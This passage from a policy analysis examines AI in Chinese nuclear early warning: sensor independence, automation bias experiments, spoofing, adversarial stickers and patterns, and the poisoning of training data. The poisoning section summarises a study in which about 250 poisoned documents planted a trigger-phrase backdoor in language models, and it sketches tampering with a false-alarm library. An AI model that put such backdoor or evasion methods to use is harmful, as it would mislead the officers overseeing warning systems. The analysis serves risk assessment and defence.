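The strength of dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule, depends on the sensors' errors being independent. Suppose a satellite and a radar each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm on a given day. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day once in 100 million days on average, or about 270,000 years.

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that affects both. With $f$ as the false-alarm chance and $\beta$ as the shared portion, the chance of a joint false alarm is

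$$P(\text{both}) = \beta f + \big((1-\beta)f\big)^2$$

For $f = 1/10{,}000$ and $\beta = 5\%$, this comes to about 1 in 200,000, or once in 550 years. Joint false alarms are about 500 times as frequent as before, and almost all of them come from the shared cause. Even a shared portion of 1% would make them about 100 times as frequent. Removing whatever the two sensors have in common would help more than better sensors.

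AI could create such a common cause. If one model interpreted both the infrared images and the radar tracks, a flaw in the model could produce matching errors in both. Two separate models might also fail together if engineers had trained them on the same simulated attacks. Officers would then see two confirmations that were not independent, while the rule still appeared to be in force.

Requiring confirmation also makes missed attacks more likely. If each sensor independently misses 1% of attacks, the two together fail to confirm about 2%. The table compares this rule with others, using the same error rates and assuming that all errors are independent.

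| Rule for raising an alarm | Chance of a false alarm per day | Share of attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01% |
| Both of two sensors | 1 in 100 million | 2% |
| Any two of three sensors | 1 in 33 million | 0.03% |

A third sensor makes it possible to require confirmation without missing more attacks, which gives Chinese analysts a good reason to want more sensors. But it would have to fail for different reasons from the others, and another infrared satellite could be fooled by the same sunlight. China also has few warning satellites. Gorgoń writes that three can support only a rudimentary network and that losing one could blind the whole system. Under a strict two-sensor rule, an enemy that disabled the satellites could prevent China from confirming an attack, however clearly its radars tracked the missiles. A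 planner who mainly fears missing an attack might reject the rule for that reason.

Sensor fusion looks attractive because it wastes less information. Suppose the radar scores its readings on the same scale as the satellite in the earlier example, and the software adds the two scores. With an alarm threshold of about 7.9 for the sum, the chance of a false alarm is again 1 in 100 million, but the system misses only 0.2% of attacks instead of 2%. It would detect an attack scoring 5 on infrared and 3.5 on radar, which the two-sensor rule would reject because the radar score is below 3.7.

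Adding the scores can also cause a false alarm that the two-sensor rule is meant to prevent. Sunlight reflecting brightly off cloud might score 8 on infrared while the radar detects nothing and scores 0. The total is 8, so the fused system reports an attack. The calculation gave so few false alarms because it assumed that background scores follow a bell curve, in which an 8 is practically impossible, but reflected sunlight may not follow that curve.

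More elaborate fusion can have a similar weakness. The Chinese paper *Integrated Target Discrimination Model in Missile Defense System* describes a method that combines the separate decisions of several techniques, weighting each by the technique's reliability and by how well the decision agrees with the others. In simulations the method suppressed isolated odd results, which is useful when one technique has failed. But if three infrared satellites reported the same patch of sunlight as a missile and one radar reported an empty sky, a method that favours agreement could discount the radar's correct reading.

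A country can fuse sensor data and still use each sensor's separate decision. The missile-defence model produces these decisions before combining them, so a command centre could display them next to the fused result. It could also refuse to report an attack unless the satellite and the radar each passed a minimum score, though this would lose some of fusion's extra sensitivity. The American system already collates data from space and ground sensors while keeping a two-sensor rule.

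### Whether China has a two-sensor rule

Richter and Tom, two students at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in April 2026 that China probably has no dual phenomenology rule. Their evidence includes the emphasis on rapid response in *The Science of Military Strategy* and the case of a director in the Rocket Force's equipment research academy who was praised for removing security measures that slowed command and control. They also cite the papers on fusion, including one from the Korla missile test complex on making detection faster and more automated. Once software has merged the data, officers may struggle to tell which sensors led to a warning, and with minutes left they may rely on the software's result.

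Apart from opposition to automated retaliation, the safeguards Richter and Tom found in Chinese writing were mainly technical. They infer that China's military would rather reduce false alarms with better software than with rules that take up time. Similarly, the Jamestown Foundation had argued in 2025 that a move toward launch on warning gives Beijing more reason to use AI to process the data.

They also list three signs that would count against their conclusion: evidence that fused results only advise officers, separate algorithms for each type of sensor, and more discussion of false alarms among political leaders. They found few of these in Chinese journals.

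The classifier in the 2020 review prompts an operator and leaves the judgement to that person. This shows that engineers at the academy expected a person to check the machine, but the classifier only filters satellite alarms, so it doesn't settle whether a fused verdict on an attack would also be treated as advice. There has been some political discussion too. According to Gorgoń, Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said in 2019 that launching before enemy warheads explode would violate no first use, and called on all nuclear powers to abandon the idea. His objection concerned the pledge, not the risk of a false alarm.

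The larger difficulty is that published papers reveal little about procedure. Engineers publish new algorithms, but a rule that duty officers must wait for the radar would not be novel enough for an engineering journal, and the military would have good reason to keep it secret. Papers on fusion would therefore appear whether or not China had the rule, so they should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether it does. Richter and Tom accept that fusing data does not necessarily mean the rule is missing.

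Some of the papers may concern missile defence rather than retaliation. The 2020 review describes infrared satellites as part of an anti-missile warning system, and recognising a missile quickly is as useful for shooting it down as for retaliating. Missile defence engineers have good reason to favour speed and sensitivity, because a missed warhead could destroy a city, whereas a false alarm might waste an interceptor. Richter and Tom make this argument about Chinese research on cruise missiles and stealth aircraft, but do not apply it to the work on ballistic missiles.

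The evidence about speed is better, since a real two-sensor rule would take extra time and the military plainly values speed. But it is still indirect, because the security measures that the Rocket Force director removed may have had nothing to do with confirming an attack. The 2013 requirement for certainty is also indirect, because it does not specify what would make commanders certain.

Richter and Tom could well be right, but their evidence justifies suspicion more than it justifies the word "probably". Outsiders have reason to be careful about separating what is suspected from what is probable. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) argues that uncertainty about China's nuclear growth has already led some US officials to assume the worst about its policies.

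Accounts of exercises would be more informative than engineering papers. Gorgoń describes a reported case, apparently a drill, in which a missile brigade received warning of an incoming strike, fired its missile and dispersed its equipment a minute before the enemy warheads arrived. The case shows how little time the brigade had to spare, but not how anyone established that the strike was real. The most useful account would describe what officers did in a drill when satellites indicated a launch but radars found nothing.

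## Why people may accept the machine's warning

An officer who sees a missile alarm from the satellites and nothing on the radar must decide which to believe. Human control of nuclear warning depends on that officer being willing to doubt the machine. Ding and Jiang (2025) argue in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* that people in a crisis will not doubt it enough. The usual name for this problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to overlook what it does not report.

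### How people can defer while staying in the loop

The United States has promised to keep a human in the loop. Ding and Jiang accept that a person will formally make the decision, but they think that decision will inevitably rest on the AI's judgement.

Ding and Jiang first cite the pressure on commanders. In a nuclear crisis, a commander must absorb a huge amount of information and make a critical choice in very little time, under stress that impairs thinking. An AI system, unaffected by stress, can sort the information quickly and offer forecasts and recommendations. Ding and Jiang expect commanders to hand over part of the decision because they could not keep up otherwise.

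This explains why a commander would use the machine, but not why the commander would stop checking it. For that, Ding and Jiang turn to psychology. They write that people mind betrayal by another person more than betrayal by a machine. They then list four habits, citing a 2015 book chapter by Patricia Hardré called "When, How, and Why Do We Trust Technology Too Much?":

- Because digital technology is everywhere, people assume that they have no alternative to it.
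- People accept a system's output uncritically and neglect regular checks.
- People assume that the safety checks and monitoring habits of an old system have carried over to the new one, when often they have not.
- Decision-makers know too little about the system's hidden risks.

Old checks could disappear from a warning centre without anyone noticing. In 1979, American officers found that an apparent attack was false by contacting the satellite and radar stations. If a later system merged the stations' data automatically, a new crew might not call them, assuming that the software had already compared the data.

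In the last step, a person approves the AI's result without having found the flaw behind it. Data for training such systems is scarce, so a model may misjudge a tense situation. It may also be unable to tell a conventional attack from an attempt to destroy nuclear weapons, because some facilities serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An enemy could feed it false signals. Ding and Jiang also expect American developers to build the rivalry with China into their models, which would make the models more likely to recommend an attack.

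How much harm this does depends on how often the machine is wrong as well as how often people believe it. If a system raises false alarms at a rate $f$ and officers accept a share $a$ of them, false alarms reach the leadership at the rate

$$f \times a$$

Suppose a system raises one false alarm every 10,000 days and officers accept 5% of them. A false alarm would reach the leadership about every 550 years. A system with a tenth as many false alarms would be no safer if officers accepted half of them because its record impressed them.

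Some evidence suggests that a good record has this effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Engineers who filter out false alarms could therefore lose part of the benefit as officers come to trust the system more.

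Ding and Jiang are writing about American systems, but a Chinese duty officer could have all four habits. Ding and Jiang still urge China to use AI to improve its own warning and command systems, which they expect to reduce misjudgement, and they do not mention over-trust when making that recommendation.

### Lavender and Patriot

Ding and Jiang use Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to identify suspected militants in Gaza, as their example of over-trust in war. They rely on a 2024 report in *+972 Magazine*, in which operators said they added almost nothing beyond approving the system's output, which they treated as if it were a human decision.

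Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong to claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. They cite a later *Washington Post* investigation and write that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

If that is right, Lavender is a poor example of the four habits. Training might help operators who approve targets because they have stopped thinking, but it would not change the decisions of operators who approve them because their commanders have accepted a certain error rate, since they are following policy. Kahn and colleagues also make this distinction, and blame senior officers when procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. Procedure matters at least as much in nuclear warning, where the Soviet officer who doubted his computer in 1983 had to depart from protocol to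 do so.

The American Patriot air-defence system is a closer parallel to nuclear warning, because its crews also have to judge quickly whether something is an incoming attack. In 2003, Patriot missiles hit two friendly aircraft and killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and identification of aircraft, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. It is hard to say how much the machine's error, the crews' trust and the organisation's habits each contributed.

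### Why officers might not believe it

Wu Xiaolong, Shi Shaozhu and Xia Liangbin expected the opposite problem, that people would distrust the machine. In the passage that Su and Yuan translate, the three argue that a system must be explainable as well as reliable, because people are unlikely to believe an instruction that comes without a reason. They also list the military's lack of trust among the main obstacles to giving nuclear launchers more autonomy.

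Part of the disagreement arises because Wu, Shi and Xia write about an instruction from the machine, whereas Ding and Jiang write mostly about information and advice. An officer would probably want reasons before obeying a machine's order to fire. But radar operators believe a dot on the screen even though few of them could explain every step between the echo and the dot.

Crews are most likely to over-trust a warning system when time is short, the system has an excellent record and the alarm fits what they already fear. The risk grows if nobody can check the alarm in time, or if officers expect punishment for ignoring it. Crews are more likely to under-trust a system that is new, has recently been wrong or contradicts an officer's confident judgement. The same crew might dismiss a real alarm on a quiet morning and accept a false one a week into a crisis. It is reasonable to trust an alarm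 somewhat more during a crisis, because an attack is more likely then, but a frightened crew may adjust by more than the odds justify.

Trusting a warning system too little can do as much damage as trusting it too much. If a system detects 99% of attacks but officers dismiss a fifth of the genuine alarms, the leadership will hear about only 79% of attacks. A government that mainly fears missing an attack would have good reason to discourage its officers from doubting the system, which would make them more likely to trust it too much.

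Disbelieving the machine can also be dangerous. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Explanations also seem unlikely to solve the problem that Wu, Shi and Xia describe. SIPRI researchers warned in June 2025 that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker toward acting, which is nearly the opposite of what Wu, Shi and Xia predict. Kahn and colleagues add that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A short note that a plume "matches a known missile" might reassure an officer who would have called the radar station after seeing only a score.

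### Testing trust with pictures of aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested these ideas on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. The sample included urban adults in China. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten pictures under time limits of seven or ten seconds, with parts of the aircraft hidden.

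In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and randomized whether its advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

How often participants switched after AI advice varied with their background in AI, which the researchers measured through knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other factors held constant, people with the least background switched 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more and dropped to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

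The curve measures reliance rather than error, because it also counts people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. The fall at the upper end is based on relatively few people, since about three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31 on a background scale that runs from 0 to 1. Confidence also mattered. People who got every practice picture wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

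Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main analysis covers only the easier pictures, where a careful participant could see that the advice was wrong.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
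| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, but they were also much better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which makes skill a less likely explanation. However, the cadet result is based on only 20 errors, and the two surveys were three years apart.

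The high figures for rejecting correct advice probably overstate under-trust. Kahn and colleagues say this analysis covers cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But it includes 516 cadet trials, and the design should have produced only about 524 easier trials with AI advice of any kind. The analysis therefore seems to include nearly all of those trials, whether or not the AI disagreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right from the start, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers' conclusion that under-trust was far more common than over-trust is therefore unreliable.

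The cadets also treated AI and human advisers much alike. The adviser's description mattered more, and they switched nearly twice as often when they read that it had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It is less reassuring for nuclear warning, because every system in a nuclear command post would be described as extensively tested.

### Whether the results apply to warning crews

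Horowitz and Kahn argued that a public sample was suitable because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from anyone else. The West Point cadets did behave differently, which weakens that argument. But the cadets were not warning officers either. They were taking an introductory course in international relations, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues call for experiments with other branches, non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers.

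The experiment probably understates how common over-trust would be in warning work. Participants committed to an answer before they received the advice, so they had their own judgement to defend, whereas a warning officer usually gets the machine's assessment first. About half the advice in the experiment was also wrong, while an officer may serve for years without seeing the system make a serious mistake.

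Other differences could make warning crews less likely than the participants to rely on the machine. Participants put no lives at risk when they misjudged a picture, and Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people become more wary of algorithms as the stakes rise. Warning crews also work in teams and can contact other command posts, while the participants decided alone.

An older study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, whose findings Horowitz quotes, tested something neither experiment could: whether people overlook events because the machine gives no alert. People who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, completely accurate indicators. If a false-alarm filter wrongly removed a genuine alarm,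 a warning crew would likewise be relying on an aid that had failed to report an event.

### Whether experience reduces the bias

Horowitz makes the best case for expecting over-trust to decline. He describes three stages in the adoption of a new technology. At first people expect too much of it and check it too little. Disappointments and accidents then make them trust it less than it deserves, even as it improves. As they gain knowledge and experience, their expectations eventually match what it can do.

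Horowitz adds that militaries want their systems to work and have strong incentives to train warning officers against automation bias. On this view, the danger Ding and Jiang describe is real but mainly limited to the early years of a system's use. He also sees some value in officers trusting a missile-warning algorithm slightly less than its record justifies, because their doubts could protect against its mistakes.

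The experiments give this view only partial support. Horowitz and Kahn's curve fits it, though switching is not the same as making an error. In the West Point study, however, background in AI did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice once the researchers controlled for whether someone was a cadet. The researchers tested for a steady rise or fall, so they could have missed a curve. Kahn and colleagues suspect that the cadets' advantage comes from their training, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

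Warning crews also have little relevant experience to learn from. Pilots and doctors find out fairly soon whether an automated aid was right, but a warning officer may finish a career without seeing a real attack or a serious false alarm. Long experience of a system that is almost never wrong could teach the officer to trust it more. Crews would have to relearn the system's weaknesses after each major update. Horowitz says there isn't yet enough evidence to settle how AI will affect nuclear stability.

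### What reaches a head of state

The participants in these experiments looked at the aircraft themselves and knew when the advice came from an algorithm. A president or a chairman of the Central Military Commission, by contrast, mostly gets information from other people and may have no way to examine the data.

Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, thinks in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a less obvious danger lies in the systems surrounding nuclear command, such as those for intelligence, surveillance and conventional operations. Shanahan considers it all but certain that AI will enter these systems. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many others feed information into them. Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its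 nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, which conflicts with Ding and Jiang's premise that American nuclear command already depends increasingly on machine learning.

Errors could then build on one another. For example, an image model might wrongly indicate that an enemy's mobile missiles had left their bases. An analyst includes this in a briefing, which a language model condenses into a summary for the warning centre. When a doubtful alarm arrives an hour later, the summary makes it easier for the officers to believe.

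Shanahan warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are seeing, and may have no time to ask in a real crisis. Leaders who did not know the machine was involved could not consciously distrust it in the way Wu, Shi and Xia expect. They would be trusting their officers and analysts, some of whom might have trusted the machine. Neither of the aircraft experiments tested machine advice relayed by other people.

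## False sensor signals and corrupted training data

An enemy could also deliberately mislead a warning system in three different ways, though Chinese authors often write about them as a single danger. It could send false signals to a sensor that is working properly, which is the usual meaning of spoofing. It could change how a real object looks so that software misclassifies it. Data poisoning happens much earlier, when an enemy corrupts the examples from which a model learns.

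### What the Chinese authors claim

Ding and Jiang write that an enemy could forge radar signals, jam orders and mislead sensors, and might even cause an AI system to launch an unnecessary nuclear attack. They are describing American systems and give no source for the claim. A forged radar signal could cause a false alarm, but jamming an order would only stop the forces from receiving it.

Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing expect adversaries to hide mobile missile launchers or change their design to deceive intelligent surveillance. They also expect opponents or third parties to contaminate training data so that the system misclassifies what it detects. Su and Yuan, who translate this passage, give an ambiguous footnote for it. Chen, Ge and Song almost certainly wrote it, because the page number fits their article and the passage uses almost the same phrase for AI intelligence tools as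 the article's title.

In the Chinese wording, the warnings that the passage describes as hard to verify come from an intelligence system. They could include warnings that a rival is preparing to attack, as well as warnings of missiles in flight. A missile warning can be verified within about half an hour by whether the warheads arrive. But nobody may ever learn whether a warning of preparations was right, because a rival that does not attack may have changed its mind or never planned to.

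According to the Jamestown Foundation, a July 2021 article in *PLA Daily* warned that adversaries could mislead a model by choosing what information to show or hide based on how the model weighs it. Jamestown calls this data poisoning, but it sounds more like manipulating the inputs to a trained model. In *The Weaponization of Algorithms and the Transformation of Intelligence Decision-Making Models*, Li Hongzhou and Ouyang Zhuxuan (2024) expect algorithms to intensify deception between the great powers, though they are writing about intelligence work in general.

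Cai and Dai (2022), in *The Impact Path of Artificial Intelligence on Shaping the Composite Strategic Stability*, warn that states could misjudge one another if someone altered or attacked the data behind AI decisions. In Su and Yuan's translation, they give three sources of misjudgement:

- Others may misread the intention behind a task that AI performs.
- Accidents or malicious interference with autonomous weapons and other AI systems may produce false signals.
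- Algorithms and political bots may spread false information that misleads decision-makers.

Only the interference that Cai and Dai mention resembles spoofing, and they connect it with autonomous weapons rather than satellites or radars. An intention can be misread without a false signal, and propaganda acts on people rather than sensors.

The idea may have come from earlier work. Cai, in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence* (2019), describes a reconnaissance drone that crashes or explodes because of hacking or electromagnetic interference, which the other country might mistake for a hostile act. Cai cites a 2018 article by Liu Yangyue on arms control for autonomous weapons. On nuclear warning itself, Cai says that AI might lower the risk of accidental launch, but that a flaw or a hack in AI missile tracking would greatly increase the chance of nuclear war.

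### False signals sent to a working sensor

An attacker can send false signals to a warning system without access to its computers. The attacker needs equipment that can produce the right kind of energy where the sensor will receive it, such as heat in view of an infrared satellite or a radio signal that a radar will process as an echo. The crew would see ordinary-looking targets on equipment that passes all its tests.

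AI makes less difference here than the Chinese experts imply. Militaries were deceiving radars long before machine learning, and even a flawless classifier would report a missile if a false signal matched a real one in every respect. Conventional software can provide a better check by testing whether the object accelerates, climbs and coasts as a real missile's mass and engines would allow, and whether its radar track continues the path that satellites detected.

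Jamming is easier to notice than spoofing, because the crew would see noise or lose data. They would know their information was incomplete, even though they could not tell whether an attack was coming.

Some Chinese specialists expect AI to make systems harder to deceive. Wen Lihao and Long Kun (2020), quoted by Su and Yuan, write that it could make nuclear delivery systems more resistant to jamming and spoofing, but they are referring to missiles and the vehicles that carry them, not warning sensors. Han Hongtao (2022) thinks AI could help protect nuclear command systems from jamming. Li Qi, Qin Daguo and Wang Jun (2020), writing about air and space defence, propose training a model to recognise targets amid electronic interference by simulating battles against a determined opponent. Such training would help against familiar methods of deception, but a clever opponent would look for one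 that the simulations had left out.

### Objects that a classifier misreads

A classifier can also make mistakes that no person would make. During training it learns whatever patterns separate groups of examples, and some of these patterns mean nothing to people. Someone who finds these patterns can change the classifier's answer by altering an object slightly.

Eykholt, Evtimov, Fernandes and colleagues demonstrated this in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018) by putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A driver would still have recognised the sign, but a classifier classified it as a different one in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car.

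Du, Chen, Chin and colleagues studied a task closer to military surveillance in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022). They placed specially designed printed patterns on or beside cars, which made a detector much worse at finding the cars in aerial images.

Both teams designed their patterns using the model they meant to fool, which a foreign military could rarely do. It could design patterns against a substitute instead, since models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, but it would struggle to find out whether those patterns also fooled the real model.

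The results apply better to launchers on the ground than to missiles in flight. A launcher has surfaces to cover, and its owner can photograph the covered launcher with its own satellites. A missile in flight appears to a warning satellite as a small bright spot. Changing that spot would mean changing how the engine burns, which would probably reduce the missile's performance somewhat.

An analyst whose model had misread a disguised launcher would see a confident but wrong label, or nothing if the model had discarded the image. The simplest check is to look at the original picture, which would have revealed the stickers on the stop sign. This check works less well for radar data, which people find hard to interpret by eye, and it fails when there are so many images that analysts look only at those the model has selected.

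Engineers call a model's ability to withstand such changes robustness. Ding and Jiang define the term similarly, but they also suggest that robust design could lead an AI system to hide its intentions from arms inspectors. They confuse the ability to resist deception, which is a safeguard in a warning system, with a tendency to deceive others.

An adversary could carry out the deception that *PLA Daily* described without special patterns if it knew which evidence the model weighted most heavily. If bomber movements carried the most weight as a sign of a coming attack, the adversary could leave its bombers on the ground while it prepared its missiles. Officers would see a reassuring assessment in which every fact was true. They could test it by removing the most influential evidence and checking how the conclusion changed. The adversary would find it harder to identify that evidence, because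 it would have to infer the weighting from outside, perhaps by watching which of its own exercises drew a reaction.

### Poisoned training data

To poison a model, an attacker has to get corrupted or mislabelled examples into its training data, which usually requires access to a supplier, an archive or the people who write the labels. A poisoned model can work normally until its input contains a trigger, a feature the attacker chose in advance, so the warning crew might notice nothing for years.

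In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues showed how few corrupted training examples it can take to compromise a language model. They trained models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), even though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

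Nuclear warning differs greatly from that experiment. Language models learn largely from web pages, which anyone can publish, while a military can train a warning model on recordings from its own satellites and radars. The finding matters mainly because it undermines the hope that a large amount of good data will dilute a few bad examples. Ding and Jiang point out that AI systems for nuclear decisions don't have a large amount of training data in the first place.

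The adversary also produces some of that data, because a military learns what an adversary's missiles look like partly by watching its tests. Suppose a model learns to recognise a missile from 40 test flights. If the adversary made four of those flights look unusual, it would have altered a tenth of the examples without breaking into any computer system. However, those flights would be less useful as tests, and the deception would work only if the missiles looked equally unusual in a real attack.

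In 2020, engineers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy proposed a library of false-alarm causes, which would be an attractive target for tampering. If someone added a missile's signature labeled as reflected sunlight, the classifier could advise the operator to ignore a real launch. The operator could catch the mistake only by looking at the original reading.

Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss a trigger. If it occurs in one recording per million, a test on 10,000 recordings has about a 1% chance of including it. Engineers would do better to record where every training example came from and compare the model with one trained on a separate archive. They could also add a fixed rule that stops the model from dismissing any plume above a certain brightness.

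### How hard it is to fake or hide an attack

To fake a mass attack on a country with both satellites and radars, a deceiver would have to produce many false plumes in plausible launch areas, then matching radar echoes minutes later along the predicted flight paths. If the deceiver had a 50% chance of faking each missile's plume and a 50% chance of faking its radar track, the chance of success would be 25% for one missile and about 0.1% for five. This assumes that each attempt is independent, but a technique that worked once might work again, so the true figure for five could be higher. An intruder in the network that carries the data could also bypass the sensors.

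Hiding a launcher is much easier than faking a nuclear attack. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed a single one, rather than decoys, trucks or other similar-looking objects. AI may now find launchers that those crews would have missed. But a state can practise hiding its launchers for years in peacetime, while it could hardly rehearse a fake nuclear attack against another country's warning system without raising a real alarm.

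Hiding a mass attack after launch would also be very difficult. An attacker with a 95% chance of hiding each of 100 missiles would have only a 0.6% chance of hiding them all. On average, though, officers would see just five missiles. Petrov disbelieved a warning of five missiles in 1983 because he thought a real attack would involve more. Officers who reasoned the same way could dismiss a real attack that was mostly hidden.

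Requiring two sensors to detect a missile before confirming an attack makes an attack harder to fake but easier to hide. If a deceiver has a 10% chance of fooling each sensor independently, the chance of fooling both and creating a false confirmation is 1%. The chance of fooling at least one, and so preventing confirmation of a real missile, is 19%.

### Why a state would sooner hide an attack than fake one

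A state that convinced a nuclear power it was under attack could bring nuclear retaliation on itself. If the nonexistent missiles seemed to come from the deceiver's territory, the retaliation would probably go there. A deceiver could avoid this only by making another country look responsible.

Small false alarms that the deceiver could deny make more sense. They might reveal how quickly warning crews react, or draw mobile missiles out of their shelters so that satellites could find them. They could also wear down the crews' trust in their equipment. This may be the best reason to fake an attack, because officers would then be more likely to doubt a real one later. In the earlier illustrative example, making false alarms ten times as common cut the chance that a crisis alarm was real from 91% to 50%.

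An attacker trying to destroy another country's nuclear forces has a more direct reason to deceive its warning system, because any delay in the warning makes the target less likely to fire before the warheads arrive. An attacker had little reason to do this to China while China planned to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating. If China now relies on an early warning counterstrike, an attacker has much more to gain from hiding or delaying the warning.

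China also has defensive reasons to deceive American surveillance. Ding and Jiang argue that AI will make China's missile bases and nuclear submarines easier to find and destroy. They describe a Chinese response that includes hiding its retaliatory forces better and weakening American nuclear surveillance, command and communications. Better concealment could make it safer for Chinese leaders to wait when an alarm is doubtful, since more of their missiles would survive a real attack. Interfering with American sensors is more dangerous, because American officers who suddenly lost sight of Chinese missiles during a crisis might reasonably fear that China was about to launch them.

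## Cyber intrusion, deepfakes and third parties

A cyber intruder can set off a nuclear crisis without faking a missile attack if the victim discovers the intrusion in its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems and misjudges its purpose.

*China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest account of this danger written jointly by Chinese and American authors. It resulted from four years of work by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. The Chinese team included Li Bin of Tsinghua University and Lu Chuanying, then at the Shanghai institutes, and it consulted Cai Cuihong and a scholar at the PLA's National Defense University. Both teams used only public sources, so they could not test their scenarios against the real design of either country's networks.

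### Why spying looks like preparation for an attack

States have good reasons to spy on each other's NC3, since spying might give them early notice of a nuclear strike or show them that nobody is preparing one. But stealing data requires access to the network, and a cyber operator quoted by Levite and colleagues says that "when you are in, you are in". An intruder can use the same access to alter data or shut the network down.

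Officials who find hostile code must therefore weigh two explanations:

$$\frac{P(\text{sabotage} \mid \text{code})}{P(\text{spying} \mid \text{code})} = \frac{P(\text{code} \mid \text{sabotage})}{P(\text{code} \mid \text{spying})} \times \frac{P(\text{sabotage})}{P(\text{spying})}$$

If a spy and a saboteur would leave the same code, the middle fraction is 1, and officials cannot tell from the code which one they are dealing with. They rely instead on what they already believed about intruders. With identical evidence, they might put the odds of sabotage at one to fifty in calm times and one to one in a crisis.

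Code written for espionage sometimes differs from code written for attack, because a spy doesn't need a program that erases disks. But Johnson points out in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* that a government could find malware capable only of espionage and still fear that it contained a hidden "kill switch" for its early-warning system.

The discovery also makes officials doubt their own equipment. If a warning system misses 1% of attacks, and officials now see a 10% chance that an intruder could silence it during an attack, they should expect it to miss about 11%. The absence of a warning would then reassure them much less than before. Leaders with similar doubts about their communications might wonder whether an order to retaliate would reach the missiles.

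Chen Dongxiao, president of the Shanghai institutes, writes in a foreword to the study that an attacked state would come under pressure to escalate, and even to use nuclear weapons before it lost them. A state seems unlikely to use nuclear weapons because of malware alone, since firing first would invite the retaliation it feared. Dispersing missiles or raising their alert level is more plausible. Levite and colleagues warn that such precautions can cause accidents, and that the other side may take them for preparations to attack. This route to war is slower and gives both governments more chances to stop. Secrecy also helps, because the public cannot demand a response to an intrusion it has not heard about.

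### The four scenarios in the joint study

Levite and colleagues single out four kinds of incident:

- A state spies inside the core of its rival's NC3, and the rival takes this for the prelude to a war.
- A state spies on a system that also supports NC3, such as an early-warning radar or a power supply, perhaps without knowing about the nuclear connection.
- A state attacks such a system to gain an advantage in a conventional war, and damages nuclear command or appears to be trying to.
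- A fault or a human error occurs while suspicion is high, and officials blame it on a cyberattack or receive a false missile warning because of it.

The second and third are especially likely between China and the United States because both countries mix conventional and nuclear systems. China's Rocket Force has both kinds of missiles and may control them through one command system. American officials have said that their planned network to link all the services' sensors and communications will be "intertwined" with NC3. Because nuclear systems are secret, cyber operators may know little about the rival's and may not realise that they have entered one.

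The fourth scenario can occur without an intruder, and it is the one that Levite and colleagues expect AI to make more likely. They observe that AI would make already complicated systems harder for their operators to understand. Engineers can often trace a fault in conventional software, but when nobody can explain an AI model's strange answer, it takes longer to rule out sabotage.

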